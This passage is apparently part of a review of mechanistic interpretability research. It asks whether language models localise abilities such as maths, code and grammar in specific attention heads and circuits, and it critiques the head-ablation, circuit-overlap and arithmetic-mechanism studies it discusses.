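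Compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that gives the method its name, makes this precise. Its classical result is that a signal with $N$ entries, of which only $k$ are non-zero, can be recovered from a number of measurements of order $k \log(N/k)$. With $k = 5$ and $N = 1{,}024$, this is $5 \times \ln(204.8)$, or about 27. That figure is only a rough estimate because it leaves out a constant factor, but it makes 100 runs look reasonable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same result for a different purpose, to study how many features fit into a layer.

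The actual runs are less informative than ideal halvings. Switching off half of the heads would wreck the model, so for GSM8K (the school word problems from the last section) Bair and colleagues switched off only 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads at a time, or about 20 per run. Over 100 runs, each head is off about twice. If each head's two runs are chosen at random, roughly one head in five is off in the same two runs as some other head, and a regression can't separate the effects of those two heads.

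The method also saves fewer evaluations than it first appears to. Bair and colleagues claim it needs up to 50 times fewer than the greedy search, or 100 instead of 5,120. But they search over the number of runs and the share of heads removed, then keep the setting whose heads do the most damage when removed. Their recommended starting grid has three values of each, and trying every combination takes 1,800 evaluations. That is fewer than the greedy search needs, but more than the 1,024 needed to test every head once.

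### What five heads cost

The table gives mean accuracy before and after removing the five heads found for each ability, with standard deviations over repeated searches. MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words a model produces, scaled so that the intact model scores 100.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
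| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 ± 6.7 | 32.2 → 25.3 ± 1.1 | 100 → 27 ± 25 | 41.6 → 8.9 ± 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 ± 6.5 | 46.2 → 35.8 ± 5.9 | 100 → 64 ± 16 | 67.3 → 47.2 ± 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 ± 6.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 ± 3.8 | 100 → 20 ± 6 | 65.5 → 47.2 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 ± 9.4 | 53.6 → 4.6 ± 3.6 | 100 → 78 ± 7 | 29.2 → 11.8 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 ± 4.4 | 37.6 → 2.7 ± 4.1 | 100 → 39 ± 24 | 38.9 → 11.2 ± 10.4 |
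| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 ± 4.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100 → 67 ± 25 | 56.6 → 26.5 ± 10.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B loses 40.6 points on maths and Qwen-2.5-7B loses 60.5, but each model loses only about 1 point on average across four general benchmarks: HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a text), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). With those benchmarks as controls, the maths heads of Llama-3.1-8B get a specificity score, as defined earlier, of about 0.92. The code neurons in the last section scored 0.3 to 0.39, though against different controls.

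Two checks support the result. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points, give or take 6, so the damage isn't just the effect of losing any five heads. Replacing the output of the maths heads with its average, which is gentler than setting it to zero, still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the damage isn't just the effect of later layers receiving an unusual zero either.

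When the code heads are removed, the Qwen models lose nearly all of their ability to solve MBPP problems, while the Llama models' scores fall by 7 to 12 points. The code heads are also less specific in Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing them lowers the HellaSwag score by 9 points.

The swearing result is the most dramatic and probably the least informative. Bair and colleagues wrote 12 prompts, such as "What swear words should I prevent my son from using?", and counted the swear words in the answers. They used about half of the prompts to find the heads and then tested on all 12. Every prompt asks directly for swear words, so a model that had started to refuse, or to censor its answers with asterisks, would score the same as one that had lost the ability to swear. Counting refusals would help distinguish these cases, as would asking for a list of something else sensitive.

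Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise their abilities more strongly, because larger models lose more points. But as a share of the original score, the loss on GSM8K falls with size in the Llama family, from 69% for the smallest model to 62% for the middle one and 52% for the largest. In the Qwen family, the 14B model loses far fewer points than the 7B model. The intact 14B model also scores lower on GSM8K than the 3B model, which suggests that the score partly reflects whether a model writes its answer in the expected form.

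### Did the search find the right heads?

If the regression works, it should find roughly the same heads as the exhaustive searches, but it shares two of its five heads with the greedy search for GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, and one of five for code, swearing and rhyming. Even so, disabling either set often lowers the score by a similar amount. On GSM8K, the drop is 48.4 points for the heads the regression found in one search and 55.4 for the greedy heads. For swearing, the drops are 85.4 and 87.5 points.

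Part of the explanation is that one head often produces most of the effect. Removing a single head from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its GSM8K score from 78.5 to 50.4, and a single head accounts for 82 of the 100 points on swearing. A method that finds the dominant head and four that contribute little will still look successful. The "five heads for swearing" may really be one head, L11H2 (layer 11, head 2), which every search finds.

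The published lists also contain errors. The list of heads for hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.2-3B is identical to the one for the 8B model, and includes heads in layers that the 3B model doesn't have. Removing just one of the five code heads listed for the 3B model, L0H16, lowers its MMLU score by 36 points, yet removing all five reportedly lowers scores on the general benchmarks by less than 1 point. At least one of these figures is very likely wrong.

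The additivity assumption appears to be wrong. If effects added up, removing one head would not change the ranking of the others, and the greedy search would pick the same heads as a single sweep. Instead, it picks a different set, which does more damage than the sweep's top five by 7.5 points on GSM8K, 16 on rhyming and 28 on swearing. Noise could explain some of this, but probably not the whole 28-point difference.

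The order of losses on GSM8K is also odd. Removing the five heads one by one lowers the score by 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. Bair and colleagues describe diminishing returns, and removing the first head does cause by far the largest loss. From the third head on, however, each removal lowers the score more than the one before. One would expect this if the heads removed later had been compensating for those removed earlier.

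Models do seem to compensate in this way. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off single heads in several model families and found that other components partly made up for the loss. The repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

Suppose two heads back each other up, so that removing either one does not lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 30 points. The regression can detect this only if both heads are off in the same run. When each head is off in 2 of 100 runs, that happens for about 4% of pairs. The search therefore misses nearly all backups, and a capability with good backups would appear to have no location.

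Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measure such interactions directly. They worked with the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B on 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. They took three layers at a time (96 heads), switched off 5,000 random subsets and recorded the accuracy for each. Then they fitted a series of small decision trees to the results. A tree can branch on one head and then on another, so it can represent the case where a head matters only when its backup is missing. From the trees they extracted a formula of roughly this kind:

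$$f \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} z_i z_j + \dots$$

Here $z_i$ indicates whether head $i$ is on or off, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the extra effect of the pair of heads $i$ and $j$. The Lasso keeps only the first sum.

Butler and colleagues used both methods to choose which heads to prune. On held-out questions, the models they pruned using interactions were more accurate than those pruned using the Lasso, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, also accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers.

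This doesn't refute the additivity assumption as Bair and colleagues use it, because they claim only that effects roughly add up near the intact model. They remove about 2% of the heads, whereas each random subset in the other experiment removes about half of the heads in three layers. But the result does mean that a head's effect depends on which other heads are present, so a list of "the five maths heads" partly reflects the rest of the network. Measuring interactions took 5,000 evaluations for 96 heads, while the additive approach takes 100 or 200 for all 1,024.

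Finally, the heads are necessary but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. This is unsurprising, since almost nothing could work with most of the network's attention gone. Still, it means they have found parts the model needs for maths, but not a self-contained unit that does maths.

### Heads for everything, and a head for lettered options

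The search found some heads regardless of the dataset, and Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. In the Llama models, they are all in the first two layers. Removing one of them, L1H29, from Llama-3.1-8B lowers the GSM8K score from 78.5 to about 1, the scores on both code datasets to zero, and the general benchmark scores by 38 points on average. The damaged model can still swear and rhyme, but it repeats one sentence of its reasoning over and over, or answers every MBPP problem with a function that tests for prime numbers.

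The universal heads fit the view that abilities draw on shared parts. Bair and colleagues remove them from the lists before measuring specificity, so some of the specificity they report comes from this filter. This qualifies their claim that the heads they find are specific even though their method doesn't look for heads that affect only one task.

The term "universal" is too strong for some of these heads. Removing L1H31 from the same model destroys its performance on GSM8K, Arithmetic (a set of plain sums) and HumanEval (a second set of Python problems), but only lowers its MMLU score from 68.0 to 67.8.

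Bair and colleagues found a different kind of head in the smaller Llama models while looking for heads used for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head, L0H14, lowered all three WMDP scores to around 25%, the level of guessing, and lowered MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%. GSM8K and code scores barely changed. Removing another head in the same layer had almost the same effect, as did removing one head in the 1B model.

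Bair and colleagues suggest that L0H14 serves knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. Had they tested only WMDP, they might have concluded that it serves dangerous knowledge. The ARC results suggest an even narrower role. ARC also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, yet removing L0H14 left its score almost unchanged (46.4% before and 46.8% after). The usual evaluation software scores MMLU and WMDP by the probability of the letters A to D, and ARC by the probability of each option's full text. If Bair and colleagues scored them this way, removing L0H14 probably impairs the model's ability to match an answer to its letter, but not its knowledge. The control with multiple-choice questions about capitals would detect this format effect.

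Llama-3.1-8B has no such head, and the search found no heads in it that matter much for WMDP either. Removing the five best candidates lowered the biology score by 0.5 points, chemistry by 3.2 and cybersecurity by 2.6. These small drops are weak support for Huang and colleagues' contrast, in which capabilities have locations and facts don't, because WMDP covers many separate facts. Even if each fact had its own head, removing five heads would hardly change the total score.

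### From word problems to plain sums

Bair and colleagues don't separate tasks from capabilities, but their datasets allow it because GSM8K and Arithmetic are two tasks that share a capability. If heads specialize in single tasks, those found with one dataset should matter little for the other.

Removing a few attention heads can sharply reduce a model's math performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads found with GSM8K lowered the model's score by 48.4 points on GSM8K and 64.4 on Arithmetic. Removing the five found with Arithmetic lowered it by 70.1 points on Arithmetic and 37.5 on GSM8K. The average for the general benchmarks fell by about 1 point or less in each case. Over repeated searches, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 ± 4.3 points, while removing random heads did not lower it.

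The same heads matter for GSM8K and Arithmetic, which is the best evidence so far for structure above the level of a single dataset. It is more convincing than the transfer from GSM8K to MetaMath in the last section, because GSM8K and Arithmetic look so different. A GSM8K problem is a short story, and the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a number. Arithmetic consists of bare sums, and the evaluation measures the probability the model assigns to the answer. Shared wording or answer format therefore can't easily explain the overlap in heads.

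The evidence from code is weaker. Disabling the heads found with MBPP lowers Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score by 16.7 points, compared with 2.7 points for random heads. But both datasets test writing short Python functions, and the effect on HumanEval shrinks to 4 points in the 3B model and 2 points in the 1B model.

The maths transfer also disappears in the smallest Llama model, the 1B. Disabling the heads found with GSM8K cuts its GSM8K score by more than two thirds, but lowers its Arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7. Heads shared between the GSM8K and Arithmetic lists probably account for most of the transfer in the larger models. The two lists share two heads in the 8B model (L15H13 and L16H21) and two in the 3B model, where the transfer is also large, but none in the 1B model.

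That pair of heads, L15H13 and L16H21, is also the study's most reliable finding in the 8B model. Bair and colleagues list seven searches for maths heads in that model, using different methods and both datasets, and all seven found both heads.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that when a model does a sum, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward neurons produce the answer. If L15H13 and L16H21 do this job, removing them would leave those neurons intact but without the numbers they need. The model would then fail at plain sums and at GSM8K word problems, which all contain sums. In that case, the two heads' role would be to fetch operands, which is much narrower than mathematics.

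Two kinds of test could settle this. The first would use maths problems with no operands to fetch, such as judging whether a step in a geometric proof follows. If the pair of heads serves mathematics as a whole, performance should drop on these problems too. The second would use numbers without calculation, such as copying a price from a paragraph or saying which of two dates is earlier. A drop on these tasks would suggest that the heads handle numbers in general. MMLU already offers a rough version of the first test, since several of its subjects are mathematical, but the published results give only the overall score.

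The largest gap is that Bair and colleagues report no results for the maths heads on code or the code heads on maths. Those cells are blank in their full tables, which cover each set of heads only on its own ability and the general benchmarks. They therefore don't show a double dissociation between maths and code, the most natural pair to compare.

The general benchmarks can't show whether a head matters for long answers of any kind, because they only require the model to choose between given answers. GSM8K requires it to write a solution over several steps, so a head that helps keep long answers on track would look like a maths head in this experiment. The 8B and 3B models also got worse at plain sums, which is evidence against that explanation. There is no such evidence for the 1B model, and difficulty with long answers would explain why its performance fell sharply on word problems but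 not on plain sums.

MBPP and HumanEval are the right control because they also require long answers but usually involve little calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the published lists of maths and code heads don't overlap. This is only weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because even two searches for code heads in that model share only one head in five. The heads are already identified, so each missing cell would take a single evaluation to fill.

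## The view that internal structure follows individual tasks and formats

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, not for doing all its sums the same way or keeping its grammar in one place. If one group of neurons helps with "226 − 68 =" and a different group helps with a word problem about apples, training strengthens both groups, and nothing makes them merge. People call both behaviours arithmetic because that grouping matters to them, but the network may not group them that way.

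This argument for the task-level hypothesis shows that a network could hold many narrow solutions, but not that it does. Training strengthens a mechanism whenever it helps, so a mechanism that helps with many tasks has an advantage over one that helps with a single task, especially in a network with limited capacity.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The best-known evidence for narrow solutions comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the components that produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance. From about the middle of the network onwards, 200 neurons (1.5%) in each feed-forward layer are enough to produce the answer.

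They then plotted how active each of these neurons is for every pair of numbers. Many of the neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to even numbers, to a pattern of digits, or to two identical numbers. No single neuron computes that 226 − 68 is 158, but together they can single out that answer. For example, if one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 130 to 160, and a third for results that end in 8, then 158 is the only result that all three make more likely.

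Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less.

None of the three hypotheses predicts quite this. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtractions, so it is broader than a single fact, but it is much narrower than a task. About 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations matter only for that operation, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed four circuits instead of one. A researcher who looks for arithmetic neurons using only addition will therefore miss many of the neurons for division.

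Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether training eventually replaces the rules with something more general. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. In the earliest copy that could add well, the rules already accounted for most of the model's ability to add, and later training mostly added more rules. This is what one would expect if training only accumulates whatever helps. However, the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the plots, so a neuron that is part of a more general procedure could still have matched one of their rules.

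Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, think there is such a procedure. They studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent a number as positions on four circular dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and along a straight line. To add 26 and 38, a model can turn the ten-step dial 8 steps from 6 to 4, and the hundred-step dial 38 steps from 26 to 64. They call this the Clock algorithm.

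To test this, they replaced GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with values calculated from their dials. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2. The real activations raised it by 8.3, and a generic nine-dimensional summary of those activations raised it by 6.1. The dials therefore capture most of what the model uses for addition.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the ten-step dial would be most active for results with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about last digits. The rules they found could therefore be parts of one procedure. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they say the Clock may be one method among several. The dials also did worse than the generic summary for multiplying by 1.5 and for whole-number division. So even their account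 supports a general procedure only for addition and perhaps subtraction, not for arithmetic as a whole.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanisms behind addition as still debated and proposes another account, in which the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it with some noise. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention and feed-forward layers have clearly separate roles in models that are good at arithmetic, but not in weak ones. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from studying models with different levels of arithmetic skill.

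### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If structure follows format, a model might multiply well in one format and badly in another. Llama-3.2-1B does. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, it answers 21% of multiplications correctly in symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as Python code. (Here the model has to give the value that the code would produce, so it can't leave the calculation to a computer.)

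The researchers in the same study conclude that the formats use the same neurons but don't always activate them properly, an explanation that doesn't need a separate mechanism for each format. They took arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B got right in another format but wrong in symbols, and copied the activations of the neurons common to all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

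The rescue is weaker evidence that the formats share neurons than those percentages suggest. These neurons are in the later layers, where they push the model towards particular answers. If the copied activations push towards 158, the model will tend to answer 158 whether or not it normally relies on those neurons for sums written in symbols. The knockout experiment, which harmed performance in all three formats, is better evidence.

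The formats do not share everything, though. Their neurons overlap most among the 50 to 100 most important in each layer, and the overlap falls as the researchers include less important ones. They also cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the last position in bare sums but fails on word problems and code. A model may therefore fetch the numbers differently in each format and then combine them with largely the same neurons. The head in Llama-3.2-3B that seems to match answers to letters also serves a format.

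### Ten tasks and their circuits

Arithmetic is a single case, and it may be unusually easy to break into rules. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared a much wider range of tasks. They started from a distinction that Mahowald and colleagues (2024) drew from neuroscience. *Formal* linguistic competence is getting the form of language right, as in grammar, and *functional* competence is using language to do something, such as reasoning or recalling a fact. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network that handles formal but not functional competence. Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models have anything similar.

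| Group | Task | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that | she |
| Formal | Negative polarity | The customer that the managers liked has | never, not "ever" |
| Formal | Word categories | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Formal | Made-up plurals | One trult, then two | trults |
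| Functional | Indirect object | Alice and Bob are in a shop, and Alice gives water to | Bob |
| Functional | Entity tracking | Several boxes with contents, then "Box F contains the" | apple |
| Functional | Coloured objects | Three objects, then the colour of one | orange |
| Functional | Greater-than | A war lasted from 1842 to 18 | 43 or higher |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital | Paris |

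They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task they used 500 prompts, each with a corrupted partner. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" becomes "The key on the cabinet". They then estimated the effect of every connection with edge attribution patching, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did. In its basic form, the estimate for the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

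$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v m ,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v m$ is how fast the score $m$ changes with the input to $v$. For agreement, $m$ is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. Hanna and colleagues used a more accurate version with integrated gradients.

They built each circuit from the connections with the largest estimates, adding more until the circuit was good enough. Their measure of "good enough" is *faithfulness*,

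$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset} ,$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\emptyset$ is its score on the corrupted prompts, and $m_C$ is its score when everything outside the circuit behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt. They stopped at 0.85. The resulting circuits are small. Subject–verb agreement takes 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and coloured objects take 3.00%.

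Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. *Overlap* is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. *Cross-task faithfulness* is how faithful one task's circuit is when the model performs another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
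| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for the formal tasks share hardly more connections with one another than with the functional circuits. The overlap is greater than chance, because two random circuits that each contain 2% of the connections would have an overlap of only about 0.01. But it gives no sign that grammar has its own part of the network, since the formal circuits should then share most of their connections.

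The overlap is higher for some pairs. Naming the capital of a country and naming the country of a capital, which are almost the same task, have an overlap of 0.43. The tasks involving indirect objects, entity tracking and coloured objects have an average overlap of 0.27. Hanna and colleagues suggest that all three require the model to keep track of a situation. A simpler explanation is that in all three the answer already appears in the prompt and the model only has to copy the right word. One of their control tasks, repeating the last of four random tokens, supports this a little, because its circuit overlaps slightly more with those three (and with word categories) than with other tasks.

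They also found a circuit for bare sums, but only in Llama 3. It doesn't overlap especially strongly with the greater-than circuit, even though both tasks depend on comparing or combining numbers. The task-level hypothesis predicts this.

### Circuits that differ but can do each other's work

The results on cross-task faithfulness are evidence against this view. Circuits for formal tasks do better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits perform them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The pattern became clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

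Two circuits can share few connections and still perform each other's tasks, because overlap counts every connection equally, however little it contributes. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20 out of 180, or 0.11, regardless of how much those 20 contribute. Either circuit could perform the other's task fairly well if the shared connections account for most of the performance on both tasks, but neither could if they contribute almost nothing.

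A median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another. This is clearly more than the 0.01 or 0.05 between groups, but far less than a shared grammar unit should recover.

The formal tasks may also share something other than grammar. In four of the five, the model chooses between two closely related words, such as "are" and "is" or "she" and "he". Agreement and made-up plurals both depend on telling singular from plural. The tasks might therefore group together because they require similar choices between words. A grammar task of a different form, such as putting scrambled words in order, would help test this.

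Every feed-forward layer appears in every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" and say it accounts for most of the overlap, but removing it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Some pairs of tasks must therefore share other connections that are not common to all ten.

### One behaviour in three models

Hanna and colleagues averaged their results over five models. Xu (2026) looked at how models differ in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, and concluded that at around one billion parameters it is a mistake to ask for "the circuit for capability X". The study covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any given token.

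Xu gave the models the indirect-object and greater-than tasks above and two others. In the successor task, the model continues a sequence such as the days of the week. In the variable-binding task, it reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them.

For each task and model, Xu picked out several groups of attention heads by what they attend to. *Previous-token heads* attend to the token before the current one. In the indirect-object task, *name-mover heads* attend to the name that should be the answer, and *S-inhibition heads* attend to the name that shouldn't. For the other tasks, Xu looked for heads with a pattern suited to the task, such as attending to the starting year. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured the change in accuracy. For most of the task-specific groups, Xu repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same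 layers.

The table gives the group that Xu names as most important in each case, with the change in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
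| Variable binding | Task-specific (filtered), −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

The indirect-object row is the most convincing. All three models assign a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on nearly every prompt, yet each depends most on a different type of attention head. Removing the previous-token heads almost destroys the ability in Pythia but improves accuracy by 6 points in OLMo.

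Pythia also seems to have a second way to get the answer. Removing its name-mover heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing its S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. But removing both lowered it by 53 points and made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. So a model may use more than one mechanism even for a single task.

Xu goes too far in claiming that no two of the twelve cells share the same leading type of head with a similar effect. Previous-token heads lead in five cells, and removing them on variable binding lowers the score by similar amounts, 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE. Other cells have no clear leader. Removing the successor heads lowers OLMo's score by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowers it by 57.5 on average, give or take 18. For greater-than in OLMoE, the effect of the previous-token heads is about one point larger than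 that of the task-specific ones.

Identifying heads by their attention pattern can be misleading. In Pythia, removing the heads whose attention patterns suggested variable binding raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Most of these heads attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. Xu got the −16 in the table by excluding such heads, but the same fix failed in the other two models.

Xu compares the search for one circuit to asking for "the protein for vision", when vertebrates, octopuses and insects all see using different proteins. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. But the comparison also shows the limits of the argument, because octopuses and humans evolved eyes independently, and in both the eye is among the most separable organs. Three models may solve a task differently, but that doesn't show that any one of them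 lacks a unit for it.

The differences may not come from the models' designs. Xu had only one trained copy of each model, and cites earlier work in which six training runs of a much smaller model, each with a different random starting point, produced different heads for the same job. Training Pythia again might therefore give a different leading type of head. Within OLMoE, previous-token heads lead on three of the four tasks, which is more consistent with the view that tasks share parts than with the view that each task has its own.

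### Is low overlap a fault of the measurement?

Defenders of capability-level structure can reply that these comparisons measure the wrong kind of similarity. On their view, a function such as working out whether a noun is plural should recur across tasks, but the network may carry it out through slightly different connections each time. Hanna and colleagues partly agree, since they consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of whether two mechanisms are alike. They would also like to weight each connection by its effect, but their estimates are better at ranking the connections than at measuring the size of each effect, and in pilot experiments weighted comparisons gave nearly the same score for every pair.

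Low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches for the *same* circuit would overlap. In Bair and colleagues' experiments, two methods of finding code heads in Llama-3.1-8B agreed on one head out of five. By Hanna and colleagues' formula, that is an overlap of one in nine, or 0.11, the same as their median for different functional tasks. The units and methods differ, so the match means little in itself, but it shows that an overlap of 0.11 needn't mean that two abilities are separate. The capitals and countries tasks are nearly identical and still reach only 0.43, so the 0.27 for the three tracking tasks is fairly high. Finding each circuit twice, from two different sets of 500 prompts, would give a proper baseline.

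The choice of prompts can also hide shared parts. In the estimate above, a component scores zero if its output is the same on the original and the corrupted prompt. A component that signals that a verb should come next would do so equally for "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", so it would be left out of the agreement circuit even if it were important for grammar. Hanna and colleagues' corrupted sums keep the operator and change only the numbers, which hides any component that only registers "+". Nikankin and colleagues swapped in sums that could have a different operator, so their method can find such a component. The two methods would therefore find different arithmetic circuits even in the same model.

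These are good reasons not to treat low overlap as proof of task-level structure. They are also reasons to give less weight to high overlap, including the 92% that Huang and colleagues found between the neurons they identified for two maths datasets. The reply doesn't explain why a circuit for one grammar task recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another.

Removing the circuits would be more informative than comparing their components. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the model corrupted, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient for another task but not whether it is necessary. They could test necessity by corrupting only the agreement circuit. If accuracy then collapsed on made-up plurals and pronouns but not on capitals, the formal tasks would share a part that the overlap figures did not reveal.

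## The view that capabilities are combinations of shared parts

Two tasks can have different circuits even if they use the same components, because a circuit also includes the connections between them. Ten attention heads form 45 pairs, so two tasks could both use all ten heads but have few connected pairs in common. This possibility leads to a third view, that the reusable units are small operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, comparing two numbers or finding an earlier match for the current word. On this view, a capability is a particular way of combining these operations.

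On this view, capabilities can be real even though they are made of shared parts. Long division is a real skill that people learn and forget, but it consists of multiplying, subtracting and bringing down digits, and the first two steps have many other uses. Arithmetic in a model could work the same way. A network would then need few operations to support many capabilities, since twenty operations can form 15,504 different combinations of five.

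The view predicts that tasks will share parts when they need the same operations, whatever the tasks are about. The indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks are a good test because they have different topics but both seem to involve copying.

### Copying names and copying colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They started from the circuit that Wang and colleagues (2022) had worked out by hand for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, and found that it also exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They then worked out the circuit for the coloured-objects task. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same.

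One difference was that the heads steering the model away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task did little in the coloured-objects task. There, the model often copied one of the two wrong colours and was right only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to suppress the wrong colours the way they suppress the wrong name, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

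The heads that do the copying can therefore use the same kind of signal for names and for colours, as one would expect of a general operation. But the researchers had to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colours, and because the prompt contained only three colours, this identified the right one by elimination. The repair shows that later parts of the network can use the signal, but it does not show that the model could have produced the signal without help.

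Hanna and colleagues found a much lower overlap, 0.27, among similar tasks. They counted connections instead of heads and used newer, larger models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, this view predicts both the high overlap in parts and the low overlap in connections.

### Universal, family-shared and task-specific units

Those two tasks are a small sample, and both involve copying. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tasks in the 124-million-parameter model GPT-2 Small. It divided the model into 168 units, made up of the 144 attention heads and the two weight matrices in each of the 12 feed-forward layers.

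Their method starts from gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

1. They take 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each.
2. They compute the gradient for every paraphrase and average it over the five, so that the effects of wording partly cancel out.
3. In each layer, separately for attention and feed-forward weights, they find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in the 100 averaged gradients. (The tool for this is singular value decomposition.)
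4. They score each unit by how well the gradients in its layer agree, multiplied by the unit's share of those directions.

The method doesn't need corrupted prompts, which can hide any part that responds equally to the original and corrupted versions. It can still miss a part that raises a right answer and a wrong one equally, because the score is usually the difference between the two. In a check on the indirect-object task, nine or ten of the method's top ten heads, depending on the random seed, were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

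To compare tasks $s$ and $t$, Zhang and colleagues measure whether they use a unit $u$ in the same way:

$$\text{overlap}(u,s,t)=\frac{\big\lVert (U_u^s)^\top U_u^t\big\rVert_F^2}{\min(\rho_u^s,\rho_u^t)} .$$

The columns of $U_u^s$ are the unit's directions for task $s$, and $\rho_u^s$ is the number of them. If each task has one direction, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 at right angles. The overlap is then weighted by the unit's importance to both tasks. A unit is *universal* if this weighted overlap is high across all pairs of tasks, *family-shared* if it is high within one family of related tasks and clearly lower in the others, and *task-specific* if one task dominates.

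In GPT-2 Small, almost all the universal units are in the first three layers, much like the universal heads in Llama. The family-shared and task-specific heads are in the last five layers.

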